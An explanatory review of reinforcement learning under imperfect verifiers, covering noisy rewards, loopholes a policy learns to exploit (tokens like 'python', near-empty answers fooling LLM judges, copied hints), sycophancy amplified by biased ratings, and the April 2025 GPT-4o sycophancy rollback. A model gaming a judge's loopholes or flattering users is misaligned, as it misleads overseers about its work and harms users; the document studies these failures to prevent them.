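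| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Solved after training | Change in points | Starting speed under the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 | 61% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 | 27% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 | 0% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 | −8% |

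The last column gives the initial learning speed as a share of the speed with a perfect judge. The figures come from applying the law to groups of eight answers, each with an 87.2% chance of being wrong. They are rough because real problems differ in difficulty, but for positive J they are close to the measured gains, which were 73%, 40% and 23% of the gain with a perfect judge.

The law also explains why the two judges with J = 0.3 gave different results. Most programs were wrong at the start, so the lenient judge, which accepted 70% of wrong programs, created a lot of variation in reward unrelated to quality. The strict judge accepted few programs, but all of them were correct. Rad and colleagues connect the difference to the late-time decay rates, but those rates favour the lenient judge, which never rejects correct answers and did worse here. Under the law, the strict judge works better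 only while more than half the answers are wrong, and the lenient judge works better after that.

The experiment supports a change of direction near J = 0, but the decline was much faster than predicted. At J = −0.1, the law predicts an initial decline at only 8% of the speed of improvement with a perfect judge, yet the policy lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. Rad and colleagues suggest that answer length may be part of the reason. The policy may write longer answers as it deteriorates, and the training software gives zero reward to any answer over the length limit. If some of those answers would have been correct, the true J falls even further below zero.

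After 1,410 steps, the accuracy gap between training with J = 0.3 and training with a perfect judge was still at least 4.8 points. Rad and colleagues leave open where the curves would level off, so their results don't show that noisy and clean training end at the same accuracy.

### Other experiments with random errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested larger models on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with three tests each. They used 374 problems for training and 90 for validation. In the main experiment, the researchers reversed the test results of an entire group of answers with probability e, drawing afresh each time a problem came up. Reversing a whole group turns every advantage A into −A, so the average advantage is

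(1 − e)·A − e·A = (1 − 2e)·A.

Here J is 1 − 2e, and the average update still points the right way as long as e is below 50%.

With clean verdicts, Qwen3 8B passed an average of 89.0% of the tests in two late evaluations, up from 48.7% before training. The result stayed within one point of 89.0% at every error rate tested up to 20%, was 2.0 points lower at 30%, and was much lower at 40% and above. The 95% interval for the difference at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the loss there could be somewhat larger than one point. The model lost 0.25 points of reward whenever it failed to put its program in a code block. The researchers never reversed this penalty, so some of the improvement under heavy noise may come from better formatting.

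Errors did more damage when they affected single answers instead of whole groups. At an error rate of 10%, Plesner and colleagues measured a final score of 88.3% with whole-group reversals, 86.3% with single-answer reversals and 85.2% with reversals of single test results, compared with 88.4% without added errors. Reversing a whole group of equally good answers leaves them equal, but reversing only one creates a false difference. The figures for single answers and single test results each come from only two training runs.

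Noise also did little harm in a second test, on multiple-choice science questions from the GPQA benchmark. Qwen3 8B scored 54.0% before training, 60.0% after clean training, 60.4% after training with 5% whole-group reversals, and 60.3% with 30%. These are the best scores from single runs, so they don't show that noise helps.

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained the one-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Training with a correct grader raised accuracy from 18.3% to 44.4% in 80 steps. When Hou reversed 10% of the verdicts on single answers, two runs kept 91% and 106% of that gain. With 30% reversed, two runs kept 61% and 83%, but because of an interruption, Hou could measure these only on a different set of questions. The correct grader had only one run, so the difference between 91% and 106% may well be chance.

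The loss may have been so small partly because Hou used the Adam optimiser, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. If random errors weaken the whole gradient evenly, Adam largely restores the step size. The law of motion assumes plain gradient steps, so it may overstate the slowdown in practice.

Hou also trained the model with a reward that checked only whether the answer had the required format tags. Two runs kept 30% and 16% of the gain, and 97% of answers ended up in the right format. Before training, almost all correct answers had the tags, but so did about 93% of wrong ones, so J was about 0.07. J falls to zero once every answer has the tags. Unlike a random reversal, the format check also rewards the policy for producing one specific feature.

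In a study by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi summarise, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. With correct rewards it reached 75.9%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was 0.4 and the law predicts only slower learning at that value. A positive J therefore doesn't guarantee success for every model.

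### Why some noise does lasting damage

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proves that noisy rewards lead to a strictly worse policy, which appears to contradict the slogan "rate, not fate". Gupta and Joshi trace the disagreement to different training conditions, since the experiments in *Noise-corrected GRPO* used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, without clipping. Under a KL penalty, a smaller J moves the balance point closer to the reference policy, so extra training alone may not close the gap. The losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the score of noisy training by about 6 points, so its absence may explain part of the loss.

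A more important difference is whether the judge makes fresh errors each time or repeats the same ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an answer key full of wrong answers that the model itself had produced. They took the key from an existing dataset and first removed the 16.4% of its supposedly wrong answers that were actually correct, which left 12,769 problems. The model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 after training on this key than after training on correct answers. When only 10% of the answers in the key were wrong, the average loss over several benchmarks was 1.5 points.

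The two kinds of error affect J differently. If a judge randomly reverses 10% of its verdicts, J is 0.8 for every problem, and the errors average out over repeated training on a problem. If instead the answer key is wrong for 10% of the problems, J is negative for those problems and 1 for the rest. Each time a problem with a wrong key comes up, the judge rejects every correct answer and accepts the wrong answer that matches the key. A single value of J for the whole dataset doesn't show that J is negative for some problems.

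The model could also match the wrong keys easily, because they came from answers it already tended to give. Zhu and Kang report that the average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct keys. The trained model did better than the untrained one when each had a single attempt per problem, but worse when each had several. Training made the model more consistent without increasing the range of problems it could solve. Rewarding format alone worked at least as well, which suggests that much of the single-attempt improvement came from formatting.

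Errors that human annotators make can have the same effect. Zhu and Kang found that 372 of 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions and matching database queries, needed correction. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. This is stronger evidence about practical training than artificial reversals are, because the errors were already in the data.

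*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) likewise distinguishes random corruption from the persistent errors of real test suites, which may accept the same faulty program every time. Persistent errors are not always harmful, though. In one case that Gupta and Joshi describe, incomplete MBPP tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems, and this inflation did not grow over 800 steps.

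A language-model judge's errors can do more damage than you would expect from its average accuracy. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the MBPP tests with a four-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the rewards the judge gave kept rising. The judge accepted over 90% of correct programs throughout. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 87.1%, close to the 90.0% peak with real tests. Each result comes from one run, and the researchers could not establish whether the policy had learned to exploit the smaller judge.

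### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, a training program can correct for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do so. The *backward correction* replaces each reward r with

(r − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR).

The denominator is J. If the judge accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, J is 0.7, so an accepted answer gets 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. The average for correct answers is then 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and for wrong answers 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, as with a perfect judge. But dividing by J also magnifies random variation, especially when J is small.

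The *forward correction* avoids the division and needs only the false-negative rate (FNR). It multiplies the gradient of each accepted answer's log-probability by FNR and that of each rejected answer by FNR − 1. In the same example, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for correct answers and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, or −J, for wrong ones. On average, the update lowers the probability of wrong answers only, which is equivalent to raising the probability of correct ones because the probabilities must sum to one.

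Both corrections must bypass GRPO's normalisation of rewards within each group, which would cancel any shift or rescaling and leave the update unchanged. The forward weight is the reward minus a constant, TPR, so on average it gives an update in the same direction as the uncorrected reward would without normalisation. Comparisons with ordinary GRPO are therefore harder to interpret, because they test both the correction and the removal of group normalisation.

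Cai and colleagues found that, with artificial errors at the rates in the example, both corrections brought Qwen and Llama models close to the results of training without the errors. They then tested the forward correction with a real rule-based checker. To estimate how often the checker rejected correct answers, they sent a random sample of its rejections to TinyV, a small language model that can overturn them. Suppose the checker accepts 600 answers and rejects 400, and TinyV overturns 8 of a sample of 40. This suggests that about 80 of the 400 rejections were wrong, which gives a false-negative rate of 80/(600 + 80), or about 12%. The estimate assumes that every accepted answer is correct and that TinyV judges the sampled answers correctly.

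Across six mathematics benchmarks, the correction raised the average scores of four models by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the uncorrected checker. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 25.2% before training, 41.1% after training with the checker alone, and 43.1% with the correction. It scored 39.3% when TinyV's overturned verdicts were used directly as rewards, and 29.6% with a language-model judge alone.

The backward correction depends more on accurate error-rate estimates than the forward correction does. Its results got worse when Cai and colleagues overestimated the rates, because it then divided by too small a number. For example, if the true rates are 10% and 20% but the program assumes 20% and 30%, it divides by 0.5 instead of 0.7 and exaggerates the difference between correct and wrong answers by 40%. With a true false-negative rate of 20%, the forward correction gave nearly the same results for assumed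 rates between 10% and 30%.

In another test, the judge rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers in all formats. J was positive for both groups (0.75 and 0.35), yet uncorrected training lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%, which the law of motion doesn't predict. Training with the forward correction raised the score to 31.9%. Since this correction only subtracts a constant from the reward, its success suggests that the group normalisation caused at least part of the decline.

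Neither correction can fix a wrong answer key, because both assume that J is positive for every problem. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true error rate for a key in which half the answers were wrong, and it still did no better than ordinary GRPO overall. Models trained with the forward correction on the original BIRD examples were still 5.1% to 16.3% less accurate than models trained on corrected examples.

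### The assumption of equal acceptance

The law of motion assumes that the judge accepts all wrong answers at the same rate. Suppose it accepts 80% of correct answers and 5% of most wrong ones, but 95% of wrong answers that use a certain trick. If one wrong answer in a thousand uses the trick, J is still about 0.75, so the law predicts that wrong answers will disappear. Yet answers that use the trick earn more reward on average than correct ones. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a checker that always accepted answers containing the word "python" caused the policy to collapse. When the checker accepted such answers only half the time, the policy did not exploit the word and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker.

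## How a steady judge bias becomes a habit of the model

A positive J protects training against random errors, but not against errors that depend on what an answer contains.

### A loophole under a good judge

In this invented example, 30% of a policy's answers are correct at the start, and the judge accepts 80% of them. Another 69.9% are ordinary wrong answers, and the judge accepts 10% of those. The remaining 0.1% are wrong answers that use a loophole, and the judge accepts 95% of those. J is about 0.70, because the loophole is too rare to affect the average.

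Suppose each round applies an exact exponential tilt with β = 1, uses the acceptance rate as the reward, and takes the latest policy as the reference. The ratio of loophole answers to correct ones then grows by a factor of exp(0.95 − 0.80), or about 1.16, per round. The ratio starts at 1 to 300, so loophole answers become as common as correct ones after ln 300 / 0.15, or about 38, rounds.

| Round | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Loophole | Average reward | J |
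|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 69.9% | 0.1% | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 92.8% | 6.5% | 0.7% | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 98.3% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.80 | −0.04 |
| 20 | 93.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.81 | −0.15 |
| 30 | 76.9% | 0.0% | 23.1% | 0.83 | −0.15 |
| 38 | 50.1% | 0.0% | 49.9% | 0.87 | −0.15 |
| 60 | 3.6% | 0.0% | 96.4% | 0.94 | −0.15 |

For ten rounds, training appears very successful. Accuracy peaks at about the point where J crosses zero. J changes even though the judge doesn't, because it also depends on which wrong answers the policy gives. Training removes the ordinary ones first, so by round ten most of the remaining wrong answers use the loophole, and the judge accepts 84% of them. Rad and colleagues mention that acceptance rates may drift during training, although their law of motion holds them fixed. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements of a judge without an answer key that rejected 68%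 of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones.

The loophole takes over much more slowly under plain gradient steps. Suppose each of the three kinds of answer has one parameter, and a softmax function turns the parameters into probabilities. A step of size 1 then changes each parameter by p × (reward − average reward), where p is the current share of that kind of answer. At the start, the change is 0.147 for correct answers and 0.0006 for the loophole, so the loophole falls further behind. Even after the ordinary wrong answers have disappeared, a loophole with a 1% share gains on correct answers about 50 times more slowly than under the exact tilt. The loophole in the example, which starts at 0.1%, would need about 800,000 steps to catch up.

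Real models have found loopholes much sooner. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted, and the model settled on these answers within about 170 steps. A language model has no separate parameter for each strategy, so an update aimed at common answers can also make a rare one more likely.

In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, the damage depended on how often the rewarded word appeared at the start, multiplied by how strongly training favoured answers containing it. With a perfect checker, the policy ended up solving 85.6% of the problems at the first attempt. This fell to 64.3% when the checker accepted every answer containing "Certainly", and to 0.6% when it accepted every answer containing "python". With "Certainly", the policy put the word in front of mostly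 sound reasoning, and learning stalled because nearly every answer now passed. With "python", it wrote code-like text followed by an arbitrary number instead of doing the arithmetic.

### Loopholes that score no better than correct answers

The loophole in the example gains on correct answers because the judge rejects a fifth of them. If the judge accepted all correct answers, no wrong answer could score higher. Under an exact tilt, the loophole, which passes 95% of the time, would then become less common relative to correct answers, and a loophole that always passed would only keep its ratio to them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports findings consistent with this. Weak software tests let some faulty programs through, but the share of such programs stayed flat in two model families and fell slightly in a third.

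Gradient training can still favour wrong answers that score no better. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study a judge that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. They show that the log-odds of an accepted answer being wrong change at the rate

p(1 − p) · [ (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q·|s_H − s_G|² ],

where p is the share of answers the judge accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The vectors s_G, s_H and s_N are the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected answers. Each points in the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters most increases the probability of that kind of answer.

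The second term in the brackets is never negative, and it grows with q because accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share. The first term can have either sign, and it is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers.

The starting share of accepted answers that are wrong can therefore determine whether correctness improves or declines. In simulations with a simple policy, correctness improved throughout when this share was 10%. At 30%, it first improved and then declined, and at 50%, it declined from the beginning.

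Moya and colleagues also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace the digits of a sequence according to given rules. The checker checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong. They first trained the model on 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Copying the hint is probably easier to learn than following the rules, and the reward was the same for both.

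Developers could not have seen this in the training data. Moya and colleagues prove that the record of prompts, answers and rewards looks the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong, so developers need another source of information about correctness to detect the errors.

### The covariance condition

A behaviour can spread even when the judge has no preference for it, if answers that show it tend to score higher for some other reason. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the exact condition for this to happen. The paper defines sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief, but the result holds for any behaviour.

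Let g be 1 for answers that show the behaviour and 0 for the others, and let w = exp(r/β) be the factor by which the tilt multiplies an answer's probability before rescaling. If E is the average over the starting policy's answers, the share of answers with the behaviour is E[g] before the tilt and E[g·w]/E[w] after it. The difference is

( E[g·w] − E[g]·E[w] ) / E[w] = Cov(g, w) / E[w].

Since E[w] is always positive, the behaviour grows exactly when its covariance with the exponential of the reward is positive under the starting policy. If agreeing answers tend to be longer and the judge gives longer answers higher scores, agreement can grow even though agreement itself does not affect the score.

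For a behaviour with starting share p, the covariance equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over answers with the behaviour and m₀ is the average over answers without it. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when one kind of answer dominates. Shapira and colleagues therefore conclude that a model has little room to become more sycophantic if it is confident of the facts regardless of what the user believes.

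If β is large compared with the differences in reward, optimisation is weak and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The change in share is then approximately

p(1 − p) · (average reward with the behaviour − average reward without it) / β.

Suppose 20% of answers agree with a false claim, these answers score 0.05 points more on average than the others, and β is 0.5. The share of agreeing answers then rises by about 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.016, from 20% to 21.6%. Under weak optimisation, whether the share rises or falls depends only on this gap in average reward.

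A similar condition holds for best-of-N selection. If U is the share of the policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer, the chance that this answer scores at least as high as N − 1 other random answers is U^(N−1). Selection therefore multiplies its probability by N·U^(N−1), and a behaviour spreads if it covaries positively with that factor. The factor depends only on how answers rank, so a small lead in score has the same effect as a large one.

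### How rare high scores reverse the direction

Average rewards can wrongly predict which behaviour strong optimisation will increase. In a counterexample by Shapira and colleagues, answers with a given behaviour always score 1, while the others usually score 0 but occasionally score much higher. Suppose half of all answers agree with the user and score 1. Of the answers that correct the user, 99% score 0 and 1% score 3. Agreeing answers then average 1 point, while corrections average 0.03.

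With β = 1, one exact round raises the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 70%. If each later round uses the latest policy as its reference, the share falls to 60% after two rounds, 20% after three and 3% after four. This happens because the exponential eventually gives more weight to the few corrections that score 3 than to all the agreeing answers combined. A measurement after only the first round would wrongly suggest that repeated training increases agreement.

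The loophole example works the same way. Correct answers have the higher average reward at first, but the highest-scoring wrong answers eventually overtake them. K rounds with a moving reference are equivalent to one round with β/K, so many gentle rounds add up to strong optimisation. The gap in average reward under the starting policy therefore predicts the early rounds much better than the late ones.

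### From biased ratings to biased rewards

A reward model trained on human comparisons learns what raters chose, including any tendency to favour agreement. For a false claim by the user, Shapira and colleagues look at *mixed pairs*, in which one answer agrees with the claim and the other corrects it. If P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer, a Bradley–Terry reward model with unlimited data and capacity assigns the two answers a difference in reward of

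r(agree) − r(correct) = ln( P / (1 − P) ),

provided the ratings follow the Bradley–Terry model. The average of the right-hand side over all mixed pairs is then exactly the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers.

If raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time for every mixed pair, the gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20 points. For a model that agrees with false claims 10% of the time, one exact round with β = 0.1 would raise that rate to 45%. One round with β = 1 would raise it only to 12%, but ten such rounds with a moving reference would also raise it to 45%.

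A reward model can score correction higher on average even when raters choose agreement more often, because a few corrections that almost everyone prefers can outweigh a mild preference for agreement elsewhere when log-odds are averaged. Suppose the agreeing answer has a 60% chance of winning in nine-tenths of mixed pairs but only a 1% chance in the rest. Raters choose agreement 54% of the time overall, yet its average log-odds of winning are −0.09.

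When ratings don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the equality can fail. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which the average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting reward model favours correction by 0.07. They also prove that the reward still favours agreement if the raters' preference for agreement is large enough compared with the model's fitting error.

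Raters may prefer agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues cite an analysis by Sharma and colleagues, which found that raters were more likely to choose answers matching the user's beliefs even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, but don't test this.

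Collecting more ratings does not remove a bias that raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers raters whose judgement shifts under stress. If such shifts are equally likely in every direction, they average out over a large dataset. But suppose raters under strain, who make 30% of the comparisons, choose the more soothing of two equally good answers 60% of the time, while the others choose it 50% of the time. The overall rate is then 53%, and more ratings only make the estimate of that rate more precise. Checking whether raters agree won't reveal the bias either if working conditions affect them all in the same way. The paper proposes ways to look for this effect but offers no data showing that it occurs.

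### How often agreement earns more

Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap with prompts from SycophancyEval, a test set that adds a user's mistaken belief to questions from benchmarks such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some, the user suggests a wrong answer but admits to being unsure. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to correct any mistake. Three public reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters then scored the answers. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models regardless of size, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

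The reward models favoured correction for most prompts. But some of the gap may come from style, because the instruction to support the user could also make answers warmer or more confident, and the experiment didn't control for length or tone.

The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They split the prompts by which kind of answer had scored higher, generated new answers with a different model, a fine-tuned Llama 3, and kept the best of N according to the same reward model. As N increased, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicted.

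Because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers, this test mainly shows that a gap measured on deliberately agreeable and corrective answers carries over to ordinary ones. Shapira and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned Llama 3 model was less sycophantic than a version that had gone through reinforcement learning, but they compared only this one pair of models. Neither test predicts how large the change will be or follows a policy through repeated rounds of training.

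### A penalty for agreement

If biased ratings can't be avoided, developers can subtract a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. The penalty multiplies the weight of agreeing answers by exp(−λ/β). To keep agreement at its starting share, developers need m₁·exp(−λ/β) = m₀, which gives

λ = β · ln(m₁/m₀)

if m₁ is larger than m₀, and no penalty otherwise. In the example where raters choose agreement 55% of the time, λ is 0.20 points, which exactly cancels the reward gap.

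Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, this penalty gives the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that training would ordinarily produce. The penalty does not change the relative probabilities among the agreeing answers or among the corrections.

In the same example with β = 0.1, unpenalised training would in theory raise agreement from 10% to 45%. Keeping it at 10% with the penalty lowers the average reward by 0.07 points, but it also keeps the policy closer to the reference, which reduces the KL penalty by 0.04 points. The net loss is therefore only 0.03 points. This loss is measured with the biased reward, and true quality may well rise.

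The practical drawbacks are harder to estimate. The training program has to detect which prompts contain a false belief and which answers agree with it. The policy may learn to exploit detection mistakes, for example by endorsing the belief indirectly. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt also takes too much computation, so developers would have to use a single value that is too high for some prompts and too low for others.

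Papadatos and Freedman, whom Shapira and colleagues cite, found that a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. But Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their own penalty, so whether it preserves the other benefits of training remains untested.

### Biases in language-model judges

A language model that compares two answers may favour the longer one, the one it reads first, or the one closest to its own style. A policy can easily act on a preference for length, because almost any answer can be made longer. Answers also vary in length from the start, so training can reinforce the longer ones immediately. A preference for the judge's own style works in the same way, and is a particular problem when a policy judges its own answers.

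Position bias is different because it doesn't depend on anything in the answer. If the training program shows each pair in random order, the bias becomes random noise. But if the program always shows the newest policy's answer first, a judge that favors the first answer will keep overrating the newest policy.

According to Gupta and Joshi, the main catalogue of these biases treats them as problems for evaluation rather than as something a policy can learn to exploit for reward. But one study they cite measured a bias towards surface form during training with a process reward model, a judge that scores the individual steps of a solution. When the researchers rephrased the trained policy's answers, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, so much of what the policy had learned was a writing style that the judge scored highly.

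Judges sometimes approve answers with almost no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) noticed this when a training run collapsed. The answers of the model being trained shrank to generic opening phrases of fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting them even though it had the correct answers to compare them with.

The researchers then tested ten near-empty answers, such as a single punctuation mark or an opening phrase, on several judges. On questions from a range of subjects, the average acceptance rate was 66% for Llama 3 70B, 51% for Qwen2.5-72B and 10% for GPT-4o. It was below 1% for OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4, but o1 accepted one of the opening phrases 10.8% of the time on another set of reasoning questions. Even a low rate can matter if the policy learns to produce a phrase that the judge accepts.

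Asking a judge to reason first didn't reliably help, and neither did taking a majority vote over several of its verdicts, since the same bias affects every verdict. Using several different judges may not help much either. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar errors that together they were worth only about two independent votes.

Training judges specifically to reject near-empty answers worked better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, marked them as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples for training judges. The resulting judges accepted almost none of the ten near-empty answers, none of which had appeared in the added data, and still agreed closely with human graders. But this shows only that the judges resist a known kind of loophole, and further training could lead a policy to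 exploit a different kind.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a similar problem in a deployed model is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

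According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), simply blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

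The covariance condition shows how a useful signal could have this effect. Under weak optimisation, the reward gap for a behaviour is the weighted sum of the gaps in the individual signals. Suppose the main signal takes 0.10 points off answers that agree with a false claim, while user ratings add 0.15. With weights of 70% and 30%, the total gap is −0.025 and sycophancy falls, but with equal weights the gap is +0.025 and sycophancy rises. These numbers are invented because OpenAI hasn't published the actual weights or gaps.

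OpenAI's tests before the release didn't stop the sycophantic update. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the model because the user results were positive. The user trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward used. If those ratings favoured agreement, the trials would have made a more sycophantic model look like an improvement.

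The case doesn't establish that the ratings caused the change in the model's behavior. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". It has not published a comparison that removes one change at a time, which would be needed to separate the effect of the new reward from the effects of memory and the other changes. Its account also doesn't show a preference building up over many rounds, because it describes a single update and gives no measurements of sycophancy during training.

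## Strong selection and the judge's largest errors

When a judge picks the highest-scoring of many answers, the winner's score is usually higher than it deserves. An answer can win because it is very good, because the judge overrates it, or both. The winner's error is usually modest when there are four answers, but among a thousand, the judge probably overrates at least one so much that it scores as high as an excellent answer.

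### When quality and error are both normal

Let an answer's score be X + Z, where the true quality X and the judge's error Z are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. As Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, an answer with score s then has an expected true quality of

s · Var(X) / ( Var(X) + Var(Z) ).

If quality and the judge's error have the same standard deviation, half of the winner's lead in score is error. That share falls to 20% if the error's standard deviation is half that of quality, and rises to 80% if it is twice as large.

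For example, the highest of 1,024 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.25 standard deviations above the mean. If quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1 point, scores have a standard deviation of √2, and the winning score averages 4.59 points, of which only 2.30 are quality. A developer who treated the score as a measure of quality alone would expect twice the real improvement. But stronger selection raises true quality in this model, so normal, independent errors can't explain why quality sometimes falls.

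### How rounds multiply selection

Repeated filtering reaches this strength of selection quickly. Let U be the share of the policy's answers that score no higher than some value. The best of N answers scores no higher than that value only if all N do, which has probability U^N. If the next policy imitates the winners exactly, its share is U^N, and another round of best-of-N raises that to the power N. After K rounds the share is U^(N^K). K rounds of best-of-N therefore give the same policy as one best-of-N^K selection from the original model, a fact that Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) use in *BOND*. For example, five rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to a single best-of-1,024.

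The KL divergence between the best-of-N policy and the original is at most

ln N − (N−1)/N.

For N = 1,024, this is 6.93 − 1.00 = 5.93 *nats*, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural. The table uses the example with equal spread, and its last column gives the share of answers that would have scored in the top 0.1% for the original model.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent single selection | KL from original (nats) | Average score | Average true quality | Share from original top 0.1% |
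|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | best of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | best of 4 | 0.64 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.4% |
| 2 | best of 16 | 1.84 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.6% |
| 3 | best of 64 | 3.17 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 6.2% |
| 4 | best of 256 | 4.55 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 22.6% |
| 5 | best of 1,024 | 5.93 | 4.59 | 2.30 | 64.1% |

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. If a model has two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, however large N is. The formula is nearly exact when the samples rarely include the same answer twice. For N = 1,024, the paper's bound implies that the gap is at most about 0.02 nats if no single answer has a probability above one in 100 million, which is realistic for long answers.

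Each round adds only 0.64 nats when measured against the latest policy, so the five rounds total 3.2, well below the actual distance of 5.9. Selection also builds up faster than the exponential tilt. K tilts with the same reward equal one tilt K times as strong, whereas each round of best-of-4 quadruples the number of answers in the equivalent single selection. This is because best-of-N depends only on ranks, so selection doesn't weaken as the remaining differences in score shrink.

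The equivalence requires exact imitation and a judge that scores each answer consistently and never gives two different answers the same score. With a pass-or-fail judge, selection stops once every answer passes. Sessa and colleagues repeat selection deliberately. They train a policy towards the best-of-2 version of a reference policy and replace the reference at intervals. They suspect that relying on ranks makes reward hacking less likely, because the size of a score no longer matters, but warn that too large an N eventually causes over-optimisation.

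### Errors with heavy tails

Under strong selection, the frequency of extreme errors matters more than the typical size of an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and bounded distributions are light-tailed. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually one is extreme and the other is ordinary. If errors are heavy-tailed and quality isn't, an answer with an extremely high score probably has an extreme error and average quality.

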